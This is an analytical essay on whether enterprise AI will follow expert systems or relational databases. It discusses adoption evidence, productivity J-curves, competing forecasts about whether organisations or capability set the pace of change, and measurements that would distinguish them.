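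User acceptance looks better than it did for expert systems. Among organisations that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text it produced had roughly quadrupled by March 2026. OpenAI employed or paid all five researchers who reported this, and more text doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Some organisations could also have stopped using it while others increased their use enough to raise the total this much. Still, staff who disliked the product would have had little reason to use it so much more.

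Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing staff sent more than executives. So the people who decide what AI should do may have less practice with it than the people whose work their decisions affect.

Gill's research on expert systems gives reason to doubt that staff would accept agents that take over their decisions, and figures for total use can't show whether they would.

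Old software is as much of an obstacle as ever. Senator points out that several people may handle one airline reservation over several days, so the database that connects their work matters more than any AI added to it. Five of Pan's 20 teams reported that existing systems, together with security and compliance rules, had limited what their agents could do or where the teams could use them.

Most of the teams had also written their own software to run the agents, partly to connect them to company systems. The agents may therefore depend on a few developers who then leave, which is one of the problems Gill found. This should be less serious now that AI models can read and explain the code, but a model can't determine from the code why a departed developer promised the claims department that certain cases would always go to a person.

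The problems that made expert systems hard to build have mostly disappeared, while those that remain have more to do with the firms that use AI. Gill attributed most abandonments of expert systems to managerial problems, so the 1980s are still relevant to what an executive expects AI to do for the firm, though they are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do.

### Richer suppliers and rented machines

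Current AI needs specialised chips, much as ambitious expert systems once needed Lisp machines. But, as Senator notes, the chips come from some of the world's best-funded companies and work with customers' other computing infrastructure. He puts AI investment at about $1 billion in 1985 and more than $252 billion in 2024. These figures probably don't measure quite the same thing, but inflation and differences in definition can't explain a gap that large.

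The financial risk remains even when suppliers are rich. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the new AI computing capacity in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic, though other companies might build it and rent it to them. If the two earned much less than they expected, the companies renting them capacity could lose money too.

Investors can lose money even when a technology succeeds. Communications of the ACM gives the example of European investors who financed too many American railways in the nineteenth century. The railways transformed the country, and J.P. Morgan built his fortune by buying struggling ones cheaply. A company that uses AI is more like a farmer who sent grain by rail than an investor. The farmer could benefit even if the shareholders didn't, but would have been hurt if the only nearby line closed or raised its prices.

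### Senator's three endings

Senator proposes that a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or explosion. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up and companies end their pilots. In realism, enthusiasm declines slowly as people learn where the technology works and use it as part of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He classifies the expert systems boom as disillusionment and the internet boom as explosion, and he hopes and expects that the current boom will end in realism.

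These endings can overlap, because a single boom can end differently for users, suppliers and investors. The expert systems boom fits disillusionment if judged by what happened to suppliers and research funding. But Senator also describes how rules became a feature of databases and one technique among many, which is close to his definition of realism. Similarly, the internet transformed the world, yet many people who bought internet shares in early 2000 lost heavily.

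The case for expecting realism is also incomplete. Senator gives no probabilities or dates, so it would be hard to say in 2029 whether he had been right. He repeats the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots fail but doesn't mention its problems. He places generative AI just short of the peak of Gartner's hype cycle, although Gartner had already moved it into the trough in 2025. He also cites some people's disappointment with GPT-5, which newer models have far surpassed.

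Senator's practical advice holds up better. He thinks companies in the 1980s too often started with the technology and then looked for a problem, and that AI is usually most useful as one component of a larger application. This would be good advice under any of the three endings. Even if AI turns out to be far more capable than he expects, the insurer will still need to connect it to the claims database.

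### What relational databases add

Comparing current AI with relational databases, another technology from the same period, leads to a much more optimistic forecast than comparing it with expert systems. Relational databases store information in tables that users can combine, such as a table of customers and a table of their claims. Communications of the ACM points out that they had much in common with expert systems. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality people disputed. Industrial and university laboratories then built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both as software. But relational databases became standard in corporate computing, and Oracle, their best-known supplier, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

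An executive in the early 1980s could have used almost the same argument for or against either technology. Suppose an executive today thinks that 20% of technologies like expert systems last, and 80% of technologies like relational databases. If she gives the expert systems comparison three-quarters of the weight, her forecast that AI will last is

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%.

If she reverses the weights, it is 65%. The difference comes entirely from her choice of reference class, since she has learned nothing new about AI. Someone who already dislikes AI will probably find expert systems the more natural comparison.

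An executive could do better by asking why expert systems and databases had different outcomes. Communications of the ACM attributes the difference to the skills that expert systems required, which most companies struggled to develop. Databases need specialists too, but one team can look after the data for many applications. With expert systems, a company that wrote rules for diagnosing telephone faults had to start again to write rules for approving loans.

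A general model resembles a database more than an expert system in that the claims, legal and marketing departments can all use the same one. A custom-built agent that needs its own developers, tests and reviewers is more like an expert system. A company that has both could therefore reasonably expect its general assistant to last and its specialised agents to disappear.

### The productivity J-curve

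Relational databases also took time to become standard, so poor early results don't prove that a technology has failed. One version of this pattern is the productivity J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises. Rice and Guerrini thought they saw it among early AI adopters.

Suppose the insurer's 60 clerks each settle 1,000 claims a year. In the first year of an AI project, they spend a tenth of their time on training and redesigning the work. The insurer settles 54,000 claims instead of 60,000, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The clerks have also developed a better way of handling claims, but the accounts record only their wages. By the third year they are back to full-time claims work and settle 1,150 each, 15% more than before the project.

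Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out this theory in 2021. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), they found that counting such hidden investments would put 2017 productivity 15.9% above the official figure. Because 2017 was before ChatGPT, the estimate shows that hidden investment in earlier technology may have been large, but not that current AI projects will pay off.

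The most relevant evidence on AI comes from American manufacturers. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) cites a study by McElheran and colleagues that used census data and found a 2% loss of productivity after firms adopted AI. It adds that productivity later improved at firms that invested in data, training and new processes. But this was industrial AI, which a factory has to fit into its production line, and an office may not face the same disruption when it adopts a chatbot.

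A formula adapted from *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) shows why early results are ambiguous:

gain so far = long-run gain × share of the gain that has arrived.

If AI has raised a firm's productivity by 2%, that could be a quarter of an eventual 8% gain or all the gain the firm will get. Measuring again a year later can help distinguish these cases, because the gain might have reached 4% in the first but would still be 2% in the second.

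Even a rising average can mislead if it leaves out the firms that gave up. Say 100 firms adopt AI, and it raises productivity by 4% at half of them and lowers it by 4% at the rest. The average gain is zero. If 25 of the losing firms then drop AI, the average among the remaining 75 rises to

(50 × 4% − 25 × 4%) / 75 ≈ 1.3%,

and it reaches 4% once all the losing firms have quit. This looks like the rising part of a J-curve, although no firm has improved. To tell the two apart, researchers have to keep counting the firms that quit.

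*The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports that American banks' profitability fell relative to that of similar banks before they first mentioned generative AI in their filings, then jumped in the quarter when they did. The paper attributes the fall to preparation for AI. But a bank can't redesign its work and benefit from the changes in a single quarter, and banks may be more likely to mention AI when business improves.

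*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found a J-shaped relationship between AI adoption and profit margins at large American companies outside the technology sector, but no clear relationship among technology companies. It acknowledges that the companies expecting the largest benefits may have adopted AI most aggressively. If so, their higher margins would partly reflect differences between the companies rather than the effects of AI.

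The J-curve can also become an excuse for any disappointing project. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* says that the returns exist but are delayed, and mentions delays of 20 to 30 years for major technologies. Nobody could test such a claim within an executive's career. But the paper also gives a schedule for individual projects, with costs concentrated in the first 12 to 18 months and most of the value arriving between months 24 and 42. On that schedule, a project that began in January 2025 should show a gain between January 2027 and July 2028.

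Before approving a project, a board can ask for a schedule like this and for signs of progress that should appear before profits do. If clerks still need 8 minutes to check each draft after two years, and the company is still paying for the same training and repairs, the project is more likely to be failing than running late.

The delay may also be outside the firm's control. Zeng and colleagues studied Chinese listed companies from 2016 to 2022 and found that AI skills raised productivity more in fields whose technology was already well integrated with AI. The difference came from advances elsewhere in the field rather than changes in the firms' own strategy. A firm in a less integrated field could spend a lot on reorganising and still have to wait for others.

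### If organisations set the pace

Current views of AI differ on how long such delays will last. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies also found faster ways to test drugs.

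This view is compatible with AI being powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. An executive who agrees with them can expect AI to transform the insurance industry eventually and still forecast a gain of only 2% by 2028.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Much of an insurer's work is hard to check too. Pan and colleagues found that the insurance approval agent got feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or patients waiting for approval.

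Gill's findings on expert systems partly support this view. Cho and colleagues make a similar argument about current AI, pointing to differences in skill, the time people need to learn, and targets that don't reward what AI does well. Their paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't measure how much of the potential gain firms lose for these reasons.

A firm's own history of change is therefore a better guide to how soon AI will produce results than the latest model is. If the insurer took three years to introduce its last claims system, it should hesitate to promise investors results from AI in six months.

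### If capability sets the pace

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He argues that it would then speed up its own development enough to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

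His evidence is much stronger than the promises of learning machines that executives heard in the early 1980s. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic says its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

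Patel accepts that progress in mathematics has been greatest where results are easy to verify. But he thinks AI research has the same advantage, because a laboratory can test whether a new method trains a better model without understanding why it works. This argument is good for AI research but weaker for insurance, where a company may wait years to find out whether it has set aside enough money for claims. For other fields, the argument depends on AI researchers building systems that can overcome such delays.

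The two views differ most on whether better AI can remove the obstacles inside a firm. It can remove some of them. Suppose the insurer needs eighteen months to connect AI to its claims database, ten for programming and testing and eight for contracts, approvals and training. If AI makes the programming and testing ten times as fast, the project takes nine months. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would take eight months. Kapoor and colleagues would expect those eight months to be hard to shorten, while Patel's forecast suggests that AI could eventually help with much of that work as well.

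An executive who is unsure can give some weight to both views. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that AI raises productivity by 2% by 2029 and a 30% chance that it raises it by 20%, her average forecast is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

But she doesn't think the gain will be 7.4%, and a budget based on that figure would be wrong either way. It would make more sense to plan for 2% and prepare to expand quickly, for example by cleaning up the claims data now. She should also be reluctant to dismiss experienced clerks, because they would be hard to replace if the gain turned out to be 2%.

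### Observations that would separate the two views

A small productivity gain by late 2028 would not settle the disagreement, because Patel's forecast runs to 2030 and is about what AI can do, not how much firms gain from it. Executives would learn more from other measurements, and sooner.

| Measurement | If organisational change sets the pace | If capability sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time from purchase to regular use | Stays long at most firms | Falls with each generation of models |
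| Maintenance and checking cost per system | Falls slowly, especially where mistakes appear late | Falls quickly, as AI does more of the work |
| Steps an agent takes before a person intervenes | Rise mostly in work that is easy to check | Rise in nearly all kinds of work |
| Difference in gains between firms that reorganise and firms that only buy AI | Stays large | Shrinks |

Maintenance cost per system should include staff time spent on checking and repairs as well as vendor fees. Otherwise, a firm could report that an agent costs $2,000 a month while three clerks spend most of their week correcting it. The cost should also be divided by the number of cases handled, because a busier system will need more checking even if it is becoming more reliable.

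The share of AI systems still in use after three years is also a useful measure. If firms gave up current systems at the rate implied by Gill's study of 1980s expert systems, about 20% a year, about 51 of every 100 would still be in use after three years (0.8^3). A low figure could mean that firms had returned the work to people or that they had replaced their systems with better ones. If AI improves as fast as Patel expects, firms may replace nearly every system they installed in 2026 with a better one by 2029. A survey should therefore ask whether AI still does the job or people do it again.

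OpenAI could provide some of the first evidence. Chatterji and colleagues used records that include organisations that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise from January 2024 onwards, so the earliest will be three years past adoption in January 2027. OpenAI could then publish what share of these organisations still use it, counting those that closed their accounts in the total, and ask those that left whether they had switched to another vendor or given up on AI.
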